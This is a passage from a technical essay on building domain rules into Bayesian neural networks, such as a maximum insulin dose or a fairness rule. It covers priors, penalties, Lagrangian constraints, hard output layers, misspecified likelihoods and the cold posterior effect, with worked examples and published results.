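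The choice of imaginary children matters a great deal. A function that exceeds M only for premature babies loses nothing if the sample has none. The rule also gets stronger as the sample grows, even though the designer's view of overdoses has not changed. A function that overdoses 15% of children loses a factor of e¹⁵ with 20 children and e⁷⁵ with 100.

Multiplying one prior by another makes sense if the second is treated as a likelihood. *Incorporating functional summary information in Bayesian neural networks using a Dirichlet process* (Raj, Cui and colleagues, 2023) explains why for a related problem, where the designer knows roughly how confident a classifier's predictions should be. The weight prior already implies a distribution over outputs, and the same quantity can't have two priors. The paper therefore treats the designer's knowledge as a "pseudo-observation", an imaginary piece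 of data with its own likelihood, and combines it with the weight prior using Bayes' rule. In the dosing example, the pseudo-observation is that someone checked 20 children and found no overdose.

### Three tests on real data

Yang and colleagues tested their priors on three datasets, each time against a Bayesian network with the usual Gaussian weight prior.

The clinical task used about 405,000 training records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. The network predicted whether staff should treat a patient for low blood pressure. The rules required treatment for patients with either high creatinine, high blood urea nitrogen and low urine output, or high lactate and low bicarbonate. Yang and colleagues chose these rules because the training data gave little information about these patients. They measured violations on 5,000 points sampled from the regions the rules cover.

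The recidivism task used records of 6,172 defendants whose risk of reoffending had been scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool used by US courts. The network learned to predict which defendants COMPAS would call high-risk. ProPublica had found the tool biased against Black defendants, so the training labels conflicted with the fairness rule, as intended.

In the credit task, the network predicted financial distress from about 133,000 records. Young adults have short credit histories, and a model may change its prediction for them only if they change a lot. Under the rule, the network should predict no distress for people under 35 even if they were using a large share of their available credit. The "effort" in the table is the average difference in credit use between young adults with good and bad predictions. When calculated from real outcomes instead of predictions, this difference was 0.287.

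| Task and measure | Ordinary prior | Output-constrained prior |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical: rule violations | 78.3% | 13.6% |
| Clinical: test accuracy | 73.8% | 70.6% |
| Recidivism, race included: Black defendants called high-risk | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Recidivism, race included: other defendants called high-risk | 10.8% | 30.6% |
| Recidivism, race included: accuracy | 83.7% | 70.8% |
| Recidivism, race removed: Black defendants called high-risk | 30.9% | 20.3% |
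| Recidivism, race removed: other defendants called high-risk | 12.3% | 15.6% |
| Recidivism, race removed: accuracy | 83.5% | 73.4% |
| Credit: effort for young adults | 0.419 | 0.379 |
| Credit: test accuracy | 89.0% | 89.5% |

The clinical result is the clearest success. Violations fell almost sixfold, and the F1 score, which balances missed treatments against unnecessary ones, rose from 0.222 to 0.290. But accuracy fell by about three percentage points, and the network still broke the rules at about one point in seven, which would be far too often if the rule set a maximum dose.

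The recidivism result is harder to call a success. With race included, the gap closed mostly because the share of other defendants called high-risk nearly tripled, while the share of Black defendants called high-risk barely changed. A designer worried about unfair treatment of Black defendants may not have wanted that. The lower accuracy is no objection, since accuracy here means agreement with biased labels. The rule as written did not mention race. As a stand-in for fairness, it set each person's probability of being high-risk to match whether that person had in fact reoffended within two years. A prior over functions can therefore be a proxy, just as a reward can, and satisfying it can miss the designer's intent.

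The credit rule also shows the difference between a belief and a wish. Heavy credit use is associated with financial distress in the data, so "young heavy borrowers will not be in distress" is a poor belief, though it may be reasonable as a statement about how a lender should treat young people. The mathematics is the same either way, but anyone who read the network's output as a forecast would be misled.

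In an earlier workshop paper, *Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks*, the same group (Yang, Lorch and colleagues, 2019) predicted the shoulder angles of people reaching for objects, using a prior against anatomically impossible angles. The ordinary network put 18.4% of its probability on impossible angles in the test data, and the constrained network put less than 0.001% there. But the constrained network's test error was two-thirds higher, although the paper describes the two networks' performance as similar.

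The same paper found that a rule encoded as a prior helped much less where the network had data. The rule was to treat patients whose mean blood pressure was below 65. The prior cut violations from 11.7% to 3.9% when the training data excluded all such patients, but only from 13.2% to 12.6% when it included them.

### Priors built from a cost function

Some knowledge does not fit into lists of allowed outputs. Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (*Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, 2024) let the designer write any loss φ that is zero when a network obeys a rule and larger the more it breaks it. Their method first learns a distribution over weights that makes φ small on unlabelled examples, then uses that distribution as the prior for ordinary Bayesian training on labelled data. For a double pendulum with friction, for example, φ measures how much the predicted energy rises from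 one moment to the next, which is physically impossible.

Their results show that a good prior can guarantee little about the trained network. On a newer version of the intensive-care data, with similar treatment rules, networks drawn from the learned prior had an average rule loss of 0.0006, compared with 0.2867 under the ordinary prior. After training on labels, the loss rose to 0.1619 with the learned prior and fell to 0.1624 with the ordinary one, a difference within measurement error. Sam and colleagues suggest that the labels already carried much of the same information as the rule.

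The prior's effect lasted better where the prior contained information that the labels did not. On the pendulum, it cut the energy violation after training from 0.0319 to 0.0025, with a slightly higher prediction error. On handwritten digits with a misleading patch in the background, it cut the network's reliance on the background by more than half and raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.2%.

*Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a cost function to protect accuracy on small groups. Low accuracy on these groups is a common problem in image datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, blond men make up about 1% of the images, so a network trained to recognise blond hair can score well on average by associating it with women. Ordinary training reached 95.3% average accuracy but only 46.9% on the worst group.

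Their "group-aware prior" also uses a pseudo-observation. Let z = 1 mean that a network with weights w treats the groups well. They define

P(z = 1 | w) = exp(−λ × E[c(x, y, w)])

where c is a cost that is never negative, E is its average over a chosen set of labelled examples, and λ sets the strength. They then update the weight prior as if they had observed z = 1. If λ = 10, a network with an average cost of 0.1 gets a factor of 0.37 and one with a cost of 0.3 gets 0.05, so the prior favours the cheaper network by about seven to one.

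The chosen examples come from a small set with group labels, and the method gives rare groups extra weight. It scores a network by its usual classification loss on these examples after a small change to the network's parameters in the direction that raises the loss most. This favours networks that do well on rare groups even when their parameters change slightly, which Rudner and colleagues expect to help with new examples from those groups.

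They tested the method on CelebA, Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Waterbirds contains pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another and can wrongly rely on words such as "never". The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. Deep feature reweighting retrains a network's last layer on balanced data. Group DRO trains directly on the worst group's loss and needs group labels for all the training data.

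| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 (98.1) | 46.9 (95.3) | 65.9 (82.8) |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9 (94.2) | 88.3 (91.3) | 74.7 (82.1) |
| Group DRO | 91.4 (93.5) | 88.9 (92.9) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| Group-aware prior | 93.8 (95.6) | 90.2 (91.5) | 77.8 (82.5) |

The improvement over ordinary training is large, but the other methods, which use group labels without this prior, achieve most of it too. Knowing which groups to protect therefore seems to matter more than expressing that knowledge as a prior.

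The prior also depends heavily on the exact cost function. When Rudner and colleagues retrained only the last layer on CelebA and left out the small change to the weights, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.2% to 83.2%, while average accuracy rose from 91.7% to 94.1%. They state that a poor cost function gives a poor posterior. The cost function also cannot protect a group that nobody thought to label.

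In Gans's three-response example, training multiplied each response's starting probability by exp(reward/λ). A group-aware prior multiplies each network's starting probability by exp(−λ × cost), which is the same operation with the cost as a negative reward. This similarity weakens the case for priors as an alternative to rewards. If the cost function assigns a bad network a lower cost than a good one, the prior raises the bad network's probability relative to the good one's, and a larger λ in the prior increases the error.

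Suppose the hospital builds a prior that makes a dosing function less probable the larger the share of simulated children's glucose readings it leaves outside the target range. This prior would favour doses above M for the same reason the sensor reward did. Calling the sensor score a prior would have added no protection in the original dosing example, where children were protected because the designer wrote down M itself.

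### When a prior is a penalty

The link is even closer when training looks for a single network, as it usually does. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule, finding the MAP estimate means minimising

−log p(D | w) − log p(w).

The first term is the misfit to the data and the second is a penalty, so any prior acts as a penalty equal to minus its logarithm. In the dosing example, making f₁ a thousand times more likely than f₂ has the same effect as adding a penalty of ln 1000, or about 6.9, to f₂. Conversely, a penalty R(w) corresponds to a prior proportional to exp(−R(w)), as long as the total probability is finite.

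For independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the penalty is

−log p(w) = Σ wᵢ² / 2σ² + constant.

This is L2 regularisation, also known as weight decay, which developers of neural networks have used for decades. Many of them have therefore trained with a Gaussian prior without ever thinking of themselves as Bayesian. A weight of 2 has a penalty of 2 if σ = 1 and 8 if σ = 0.5.

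A prior over functions becomes a penalty on outputs instead of weights. Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, use both at once. For each output of the network, their penalty is

(τ_f / 2) f(C, w)ᵀ K⁻¹ f(C, w)

plus one shared weight penalty, (τ_w / 2) Σ wᵢ². Here C is a set of context points, and τ_f and τ_w set the strength of each part. The output penalty resembles the one in FSP-Laplace, but K comes from the features of a pretrained or randomly initialised network, so the designer doesn't have to choose a kernel. It favours outputs near zero at the context points. In a classifier, zero outputs make all classes equally likely, which is a sensible default for unfamiliar images.

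In one test, an image classifier pretrained on a large dataset was trained further on CIFAR-10, with and without the output penalty. Accuracy was 96.2% in both cases, but the penalty reduced the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy from 3.2% to 1.3%.

The same default would be dangerous in the hospital. In regression, developers often rescale the training outputs to have mean zero, so an output of zero means the training average. With only adult records, the penalty would pull children's predicted doses towards the average adult dose. The context points only determine where the penalty applies, so the designer still has to specify what the network should do there.

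Reducing a prior to a MAP estimate also has a drawback, because the most probable weights don't always give the most probable function. Suppose a network has one weight w with a standard Gaussian prior and computes a line with slope e^w. The most probable weight is 0, which gives a slope of 1. But the probability density of the slope peaks at e⁻¹, or about 0.37, because the exponential maps equal ranges of w to narrower ranges of slope when the slope is small. A designer who penalises weights and one who penalises slopes can therefore start from the same prior and get different answers. Rudner and colleagues note that an exact correction exists but takes too much computation for large networks.

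### Penalties that adjust during training

A fixed penalty is easy to use but hard to set, because its size doesn't tell anyone how often the network will break the rule. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should state non-negotiable requirements as constraints instead. A constraint tells training to minimise a loss L(w) while keeping some quantity G(w) at or below a limit d. A common way to do this is the Lagrangian method, which minimises

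L(w) + λ(G(w) − d)

and updates the weight λ along the way:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(G(w) − d))

where η is a step size. While the network exceeds the limit, λ grows and the penalty gets stronger. When the network has room to spare, λ shrinks and training concentrates on the original loss.

Ramirez and colleagues compared the two methods on a small classification task, where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none produced an average of 70%. The 14 smallest left it between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. Using the same 20 numbers as step sizes, the Lagrangian method reached 70% with 15 of them. Its accuracy was then 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed penalty that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty,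 but each attempt requires a full training run. In another example, a search for the right penalty took seven runs.

They also argue that explicit limits make teams more accountable. Everyone can see that raising the allowed limit from 1% to 3% relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient or a prior's strength looks like routine tuning. Few hospital managers would notice that γ had gone from 5 to 3, but they would notice a higher M.

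The Lagrangian method also has an advantage over a prior of fixed strength when a requirement should hold despite contrary data. Enough contrary records can outweigh the prior, but under a Lagrangian constraint, λ rises until the network meets the limit, however many records contradict the rule. This is harmful if the designer is wrong about the rule and the records are right.

Constrained reinforcement learning applies the same idea to policies. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most d. Suppose aggressive insulin dosing earns 10 points a day but causes dangerously low blood sugar on 8% of days, while cautious dosing earns 6 points and never does. If the hospital limits such days to 2%, the best policy doses aggressively on a quarter of days and cautiously on the rest, for an average of 7 points a day.

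No fixed penalty makes this policy score higher than every alternative. Always dosing aggressively scores highest if the penalty per episode is below 50 points, and always dosing cautiously scores highest if it is above 50. At exactly 50, every mixture of the two scores the same. A constraint can select the right mixture, but a limit on averages can still be weak. The policy meets the limit even though it exposes patients to a dangerous treatment on a quarter of days, and the limit doesn't prevent the same patients from bearing most of the risk.

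Language-model developers can use this method too. Ramirez and colleagues cite Safe RLHF, a 2024 method by Dai and others that trains a model to be helpful while keeping harmfulness below a threshold. Separate models, trained on people's judgements, estimate helpfulness and harmfulness. Once estimated harm reaches the threshold, the constraint stops training from increasing it further in exchange for more helpfulness. But this moves the proxy problem from the reward to the harm estimate, because a harmful answer that the harm model wrongly scores as safe still meets the constraint.

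Constraints have other drawbacks. The multiplier can oscillate and may need extra tuning to stabilize. A network that satisfies a constraint on its training data may still violate it on new inputs. Ramirez and colleagues concede this, but point out that fixed penalties have the same weakness. They recommend penalties for preferences with no clear threshold.

### Networks that cannot break the rule

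For some rules, a designer can remove the possibility of violation altogether. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, add a final layer that maps whatever the rest of the network produces into the permitted set. For the dosing model, the last step could be

dose = M / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is the network's raw output. A z of 0 gives half the maximum dose and a z of 3 gives 95% of it, but no value of z gives more than M. This holds for every patient and every setting of the weights, even before training.

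The method works for any convex region with flat sides and corners, where convex means that a straight line between two permitted points stays inside the region. The network assigns a positive weight to each corner, with the weights adding up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the corners. The limits can differ from case to case, so M could depend on the child's body weight. Brosowsky and colleagues describe using this method for a car that follows another vehicle, where the limits help prevent collisions.

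Another approach is projection, which *Pinet* (2025) uses to replace the network's raw output with the nearest permitted one. Since the output always obeys the rule, training doesn't have to trade the rule off against the main objective. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) describes HardNet, an architecture that enforces its constraints by construction and can still approximate any suitable function that obeys them.

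*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) compares projection with a soft penalty. The networks predicted nine quantities in a chemical distillation process, and four of the process's balance equations were linear in those quantities. With the same architecture and training routine, the network with a soft penalty kept violating the equations, while projection enforced them exactly.

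Exact enforcement is harder for complicated rules. *ENFORCE* (2025) handles nonlinear constraints by repeating the projection until the error is below a chosen tolerance. It also explains that soft penalties remain popular in scientific machine learning because they work with constraints of any complexity and often perform well in practice, although they don't guarantee that the constraints will be satisfied.

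A hard constraint also doesn't help a network choose well among the permitted outputs. Suppose a network trained on adults outputs a raw dose of 1.5M for a child. Projection reduces it to the maximum, M. If most children get raw doses above M, most will receive the maximum dose, whether or not they need it. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that researchers know less about how close such networks come to the best permitted solution, especially when the final layer changes the output a lot. In this example, the final layer cuts the child's dose by a third.

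The guarantee also depends on the rule receiving correct inputs. If the software misreads a child's age in months as years, the final layer will enforce the adult limit for that child.

### What the full posterior adds

A penalty or a hard layer usually leaves the designer with one network, while a full posterior keeps many, weighted by how well they fit both the data and the rule. In one of Yang and colleagues' simulations, the constrained network's predictions narrowed to fit the allowed range near where the rule applied and stayed as uncertain as the ordinary network's elsewhere. In another, a forbidden region blocked the middle of the output range, and the posterior included some functions that passed above it and others that passed below. A single penalised network could have followed only one of these routes, with no sign that the other existed.

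The posterior can also reflect doubt about the rule itself. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona, 2026) treats an equation as a noisy observation with variance r. The equation must hold exactly when r is zero and has almost no effect when r is very large. Suppose a network predicts a total heat of 10 and contributions of 6 and 3 from its two sources, with a variance of 1 for each prediction. The predicted total is 1 higher than the sum of the sources. With r = 0, the correction moves each prediction by 1/3, to 9.67, 6.33 and 3.33, so the sources add up to the total. With r = 3, it moves each prediction by 1/6, which leaves half of the discrepancy.

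Marsh and colleagues also place a prior on r and let training adjust it. They tested this on a simulated lithium-ion battery with two known equations, one for voltages and one for heat. Their network was about as accurate as an ordinary Bayesian network, and its median violation was more than 100 times smaller for the voltage equation and more than 10,000 times smaller for the heat equation. These are among the strongest recent results for a rule inside a Bayesian network, but the method so far handles only linear equations and could not express a maximum dose.

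The learned tolerances are less convincing. For the voltage equation, the estimate of r fell to about 0.00001, a clear sign that the data supported the equation. For the heat equation, the posterior for log r (mean −1.99, standard deviation 1.00) was almost identical to the prior (mean −2, standard deviation 1). Marsh and colleagues interpret this looser tolerance as something the method learned from noisier measurements, but the data had barely changed it from the designer's guess.

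The full posterior no longer guarantees that functions follow the rule. Giving forbidden functions a probability of exactly zero would restore the guarantee in theory, but Yang and colleagues found this numerically unstable, particularly for gradient-based methods. They suggest rejection sampling instead, which draws functions from the posterior and discards those that break the rule.

Discarding functions that break the rule is practical only if enough functions survive. In their test on a one-dimensional problem, they drew 100 functions from each network. All 100 from the ordinary network broke the rule, so none were left. The output-constrained prior had checked the rule at just five inputs, yet only 4% of its functions broke the rule and had to be discarded.

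The hospital could run this check for each child at the time of dosing. The software would calculate the dose under every sampled function, discard any dose above M, and average the rest. The average could not exceed M, even for a child unlike anyone in the earlier sample. If every dose were above M, the software could call a doctor instead of giving a dose.

Averaging is safe here because any dose between two permitted doses is also permitted. It could break a rule that leaves a gap between permitted ranges. If a dose must be either at most 2 units or at least 6, functions that output 2 and 6 would both pass the check, but their average of 4 would break the rule, so the software would also have to check the final dose.

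## What happens when the data disagree with the prior

In the dosing example, the designer made the safe function f₁ a thousand times more likely than the unsafe function f₂, and adult records left those odds unchanged. Records of children can change the odds, because Bayes' rule multiplies them by a ratio for each new record:

new odds = old odds × p(record | f₁) / p(record | f₂)

Suppose some doctors gave children high doses, so that each child's record is twice as probable under f₂ as under f₁. Each record then halves the odds for f₁, so ten records divide them by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and cancel the designer's preference. The table shows the odds for f₁ under this prior, a stronger one, and one that gives f₂ a probability of zero.

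| Children's records | Prior odds of 1,000 to 1 | Prior odds of 1,000,000 to 1 | f₂ given zero probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 | f₁ certain |
| 10 | about even | 977 to 1 | f₁ certain |
| 20 | 1 to 1,049 | about even | f₁ certain |
| 30 | 1 to 1.07 million | 1 to 1,074 | f₁ certain |

If the prior is made a thousand times stronger, the data need only ten more records to override it, because the prior enters the calculation once, while every record multiplies the odds again.

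### Why priors fade, and when they cannot

The same thing happens when a model estimates a number. Suppose the hospital estimates how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose on average, and its prior carries as much information as ten records. The prior's guess has a weight of 10% in the estimate after 90 real records, and 1% after 990. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem generalizes this to models with a fixed number of parameters. If the likelihood is correct, the prior gives some probability to the region around the true values, and some technical conditions hold, the posterior narrows to a Gaussian around those values as records accumulate, regardless of the rest of the prior.

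This theorem often doesn't apply to neural networks. Arbel and colleagues point out that it suits models with fewer parameters than data points, whereas networks usually have far more parameters. Fortuin adds that with limited data and many dimensions, a prior can still strongly influence the posterior. A designer therefore can't assume that the data will override a network's bad prior or that a good prior will keep its influence.

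A hypothesis with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the data, because zero times any likelihood is zero. The advice to give every possibility some probability is known as Cromwell's rule. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) shows how much following this rule can affect the conclusions. If a prior gives no probability to the truth or anything near it, moving one millionth of its probability onto the truth changes no event's prior probability by more than one millionth. But with enough data, the posterior will then converge on the truth, which it could never do under the original prior.

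If the children's records come from a ward that routinely overdosed its patients, the designer wants to keep f₁ despite them, and only a prior of zero for f₂ guarantees that. But if a slipped decimal point made M a tenth of what the designer intended, records of children who needed more insulin and did well on it should overturn f₁, and a prior of zero for f₂ prevents that. The network that predicted COMPAS scores faced the first problem, bad data, because training weighed its fairness rule against biased labels. A final layer that caps every dose at M has the second, a mistaken prior that can't be corrected, because no amount of data can raise the cap.

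The odds calculation treats both kinds of record alike, so changing the strength of the prior cannot separate them. The designer has to separate them in the likelihood, by specifying what a recorded dose is evidence of. If the model assumes that half of recorded doses are unrelated to good practice, and gives those doses the same probability as f₁ does, the ratio per record falls from 2 to 1.5. Cancelling the prior then takes 18 records instead of ten. If nine-tenths are unrelated, it takes 73. If the model treats recorded doses as no evidence of what the designer would approve, the records never change the odds, and corrections have to come from people who can edit M. That may be the best arrangement for a safety limit, provided someone reviews the limit.

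### When the likelihood is wrong

The likelihood is therefore part of the specification too, and errors in it can outlast errors in the prior. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that in models with a fixed number of parameters, more data weakens the prior's influence but generally does not correct a wrong likelihood. The posterior still narrows, but around the parameters that bring the wrong model closest to the real data distribution in KL divergence. Its spread also no longer matches how much the estimates would vary across repeated samples.

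The closest match can still be badly wrong about what matters. Suppose the hospital models errors in its glucose forecasts as Gaussian. With enough data, the model will learn the correct average and spread of the errors, whatever their true distribution. It will put the probability of an error at least six standard deviations from the average at about two in a billion. Owhadi and colleagues point out that under other distributions with the same average and spread, the probability can be as high as 1 in 36, about 14 million times greater. A mismatch that extreme would soon show up in the data, but a milder one might not, and rare large errors are the ones that would harm patients.

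### How a tiny change can reverse a conclusion

Real models are always slightly wrong, so it matters how much a small error can change a conclusion. Owhadi and colleagues studied this by fixing the data, the measurement precision and the quantity to estimate, such as the probability of dangerously low blood sugar. They then let each distribution in the model vary, as long as no event's probability changed by more than some small amount α.

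Their first theorem covers almost any model that doesn't assign positive probability to a single exact value. However small α is, if the measurements are precise enough, some permitted change moves the posterior estimate arbitrarily close to the highest value the original prior allowed, or beyond it, and another does the same for the lowest value. This holds for any number of observations.

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan's second theorem covers a designer who specifies some features of the prior and leaves the rest open. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2018) applies it to estimating the average of a quantity between 0 and 1. The designer states beliefs about the average, the average square, the average cube and so on, for a finite number of features. Two priors that agree on all of these features can still produce different estimates from the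 same precise data, one near 0 and the other near 1.

The dosing odds show how this can happen. Suppose a child's record shows a dose of 4.217 units and is equally probable under f₁ and f₂. Suppose we then cut the probability that f₁ gives to doses within 0.001 units of 4.217 by a factor of a billion. This barely affects f₁'s predictions, because doses rarely fall in such a narrow range. But the record's probability under f₁ is now a billionth of what it was, so the odds go from 1,000 to 1 in favour of f₁ to a million to 1 against it. Owhadi and colleagues use the same billionfold cut in an example where one observation at 0.5 moves the estimated average from 0.5 to nearly 1.

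One objection is that nobody could write this gap into a model without first seeing the record. Owhadi and colleagues answer that sensitivity analysis always looks for the worst prior after seeing the data, so this objection would rule out the whole method. That defends the theorems, but a designer who writes a prior in advance would be very unlucky to leave a gap exactly where a record later falls. Owhadi and colleagues also accept that worst-case bounds are not the only measure of robustness.

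Another reply is that the worst priors make the observed data absurdly improbable. To test this, Owhadi and colleagues limited how much the probability of each observation could differ from a reference value. In their example, the prior estimate of a probability can be at most 0.5. If each observation's probability can be up to γ times higher or lower than the reference, the highest possible posterior estimate after n precise observations is

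1 / (1 + γ⁻²ⁿ).

With γ = 1, the data cannot favour any distribution over another, so the bound stays at 0.5 and no learning occurs. With γ = 1.1, the bound rises to 0.87 after ten observations and 0.9999 after fifty. Small differences compound here, as the two-to-one ratios did in the dosing example. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict, because if data can change a conclusion, errors in the model can too.

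The total error reaches these bounds only if all the small errors push in the same direction. Independent errors would partly cancel, but a glucose sensor that always reads slightly high could cause a consistent error. Such a bias seems a more realistic danger for the hospital than a gap around one record.

The effect also depends heavily on how precise the measurements are. In one version of the second theorem, the designer starts with an estimate of 0.5, and a formula gives the measurement precision at which some permitted prior is sure to push the estimate to 0.9. If the designer has fixed only one feature, that precision is about one millionth. With ten features, it is about 10⁻⁴⁴, far finer than any instrument can achieve. Owhadi and colleagues accept that this kind of brittleness may disappear at a given precision once the designer fixes enough features, and they suggest using coarser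 models. If the hospital rounded doses to the nearest unit, an error could have the same effect only by changing the probability of a whole unit's range, which a designer would be much more likely to notice.

### A regression that overfits because of its easiest data

An ordinary-looking error in the likelihood can also cause problems, even when no one has searched for the worst case. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) generated data by tossing a fair coin for each point. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was Gaussian noise with mean zero. On tails, the point was exactly (0, 0). The best prediction is therefore y = 0 for every x.

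Grünwald and van Ommen fitted polynomials of degree up to 50, with a prior that gave substantial probability to the simplest ones. The model contained the correct flat line, and its only error was to assume equal noise everywhere, when about half the points, all at (0, 0), had none. With 100 points, standard Bayesian inference still produced a wiggly curve that predicted badly. Inference worked well once they removed the points at (0, 0). In their wider experiments, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models as the data increased. When they used a single large model instead of choosing among many, the posterior eventually recovered, but needed far more data than a correct model would.

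It's strange that points exactly on the right line do this. A likely reason is that a posterior averages over many curves. If the curves all pass near (0, 0) but differ elsewhere, their combined prediction has little spread at zero and a wide spread everywhere else. This imitates the uneven noise, which no single curve in the model can do. The mixture therefore gives the data a higher probability than the flat line does, even though its average curve predicts worse.

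Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to give the likelihood less weight:

p(f | D) ∝ p(D | f)^η × p(f)

When η = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and when η = 0, the data have no effect. SafeBayes chooses η by testing predictions on each new data point in turn. In the polynomial example, it chose an η of about 0.4 and removed most of the overfitting. It also did nearly as well as standard Bayes when the model was correct. Treating η as another unknown and learning it by Bayes' rule did not work nearly as well.

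Down-weighting the data also makes a prior last longer. With η = 0.4, a record that favors the unsafe dosing function two to one counts as only 1.32 to one, so it takes 25 such records, rather than ten, to cancel odds of 1,000 to 1 against that function. However, a prior with the wrong M would last longer too. Grünwald and van Ommen built the data in their experiment to show what can go wrong, and they say further study is needed to learn whether this happens with real data. Cross-validation and other standard ways of choosing a model also had serious problems on these data, so the failure is not unique to priors.

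Jewson reviews several related fixes. Coarsened posteriors condition on the model producing data close to the observed records, not identical to them. Other methods replace the log-likelihood with a loss less sensitive to outliers. Under the log-likelihood, the penalty grows without limit as the probability a function assigns to a record approaches zero, so one mistyped dose can outweigh many good records. Noise models with heavier tails reduce this effect, but the designer still has to decide how far to trust an unusual record.

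### Cold posteriors

Statisticians who worry about a wrong likelihood usually make the posterior less certain. In deep learning, researchers have often had better results from making it more certain. They raise the whole posterior to a power:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) × p(w)]^(1/T)

T is the temperature, and T = 1 gives Bayes' rule. A cold posterior, with T below 1, has the same most probable hypothesis but gives the others less probability. At T = 0.5, for example, odds of 30 to 1 become 900 to 1. At T = 0, only the most probable weights remain. Unlike η, the temperature rescales the prior as well as the likelihood.

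Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that the ordinary posterior (T = 1) predicted worse than a single network trained in the usual way. They tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on film reviews. For images, temperatures below 0.1 clearly improved accuracy, and even T = 0.0001 gave better results than T = 1. For reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They knew of no published Bayesian deep learning that performed well at T = 1. Many earlier papers had used colder posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake.

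Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the effect. Each network drawn from their Gaussian weight prior put most images into the same few classes, as Tran and colleagues also found with a smaller network. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect. They also tested their sampling method on small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior. T = 1 performed best in that test, as it should.

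Other researchers have since proposed several explanations:

- **Bad priors.** Trained networks contain more extreme weights than a Gaussian prior expects. Heavy-tailed priors, which make extreme weights more probable, reduced the effect in some experiments.
- **Data augmentation.** Developers often train on shifted or mirrored copies of each image, which the likelihood doesn't properly account for. One group found that this explained most of the effect in its experiments, but another found that the effect could remain after a more careful treatment of the copies.
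- **Curated labels.** Suppose each annotator is right nine times in ten on a two-class task, and a dataset keeps only images on which three annotators agree. One label favours its class by 9 to 1, but three matching labels favour it by 9³, or 729 to 1. A likelihood that counts them as one label understates the evidence, so sharpening it would be a correction.

Arbel and colleagues concluded that no explanation fully accounted for the effect. Work in 2025 and 2026 has widened the dispute. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) found the cold posterior effect in deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning where a network predicts the future reward of each action. Lower temperatures improved performance on several simple video games, even without data augmentation. Replacing the Gaussian weight prior with a heavier-tailed one, or with one learned from other tasks,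 also helped. The usual Gaussian likelihood fitted the prediction errors badly, and a better one was hard to find because the errors shifted as the policy changed.

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect can occur even when the prior and likelihood are both correct. The paper studies mean-field inference, a popular approximation that treats the weights as independent in the posterior. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with a standard Gaussian prior on each weight, and trains on 100 records with a noise variance of 1. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1 in every record, the data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. The table shows the variance of the prediction, excluding noise.

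| Input | Exact posterior | Mean-field approximation | Temperature that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 (like the data) | 0.010 | 0.020 | about 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 (unlike the data) | 2.000 | 0.020 | about 100 |

Cooling improves the approximation for familiar inputs, where it is too uncertain, but worsens it for unfamiliar inputs, where it is already far too confident. Odgers and colleagues proved this only for linear regression, but it is a clear case where a better prior would not help.

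The broadest recent comparison also suggests that the cold posterior effect comes more from the approximation than from the prior. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) tested seven inference methods with up to four weight priors on three image datasets, without augmentation. Changing the prior made little difference to accuracy or the best temperature, while changing the inference method often made a large difference. The cold posterior effect was strong with mean-field methods and much weaker with methods that train several networks and push them apart. Heavy-tailed priors had helped in earlier work that used slower, more accurate sampling, so a crude approximation may hide the benefit of a better prior.

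Cheng and colleagues stress that priors still matter despite these results. They compared simple weight priors, not priors over functions or rules such as a maximum dose. They advise choosing the inference method first and then tuning the temperature on validation data, which are examples held back from training. This could be risky for the hospital if all its validation records come from adults, because the best temperature for adults could make the software too confident about children.

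## How the prior governs inputs unlike the training data

A prior over functions should help the hospital most with patients unlike those in its records. The software could call a doctor whenever functions drawn from the posterior give different predictions for a patient. This works only if the prior favours functions whose predictions differ for patients who need a doctor's judgement, and if training enforces the prior for those patients.

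### Disagreement as a warning

Suppose the software draws 100 dosing functions from the posterior. Their doses range from 4.8 to 5.2 units for a typical adult, but from 0.1 to 6 units for a premature baby. If the software refers a patient to a doctor whenever this range is wider than 1 unit, it will refer the baby but not the adult.

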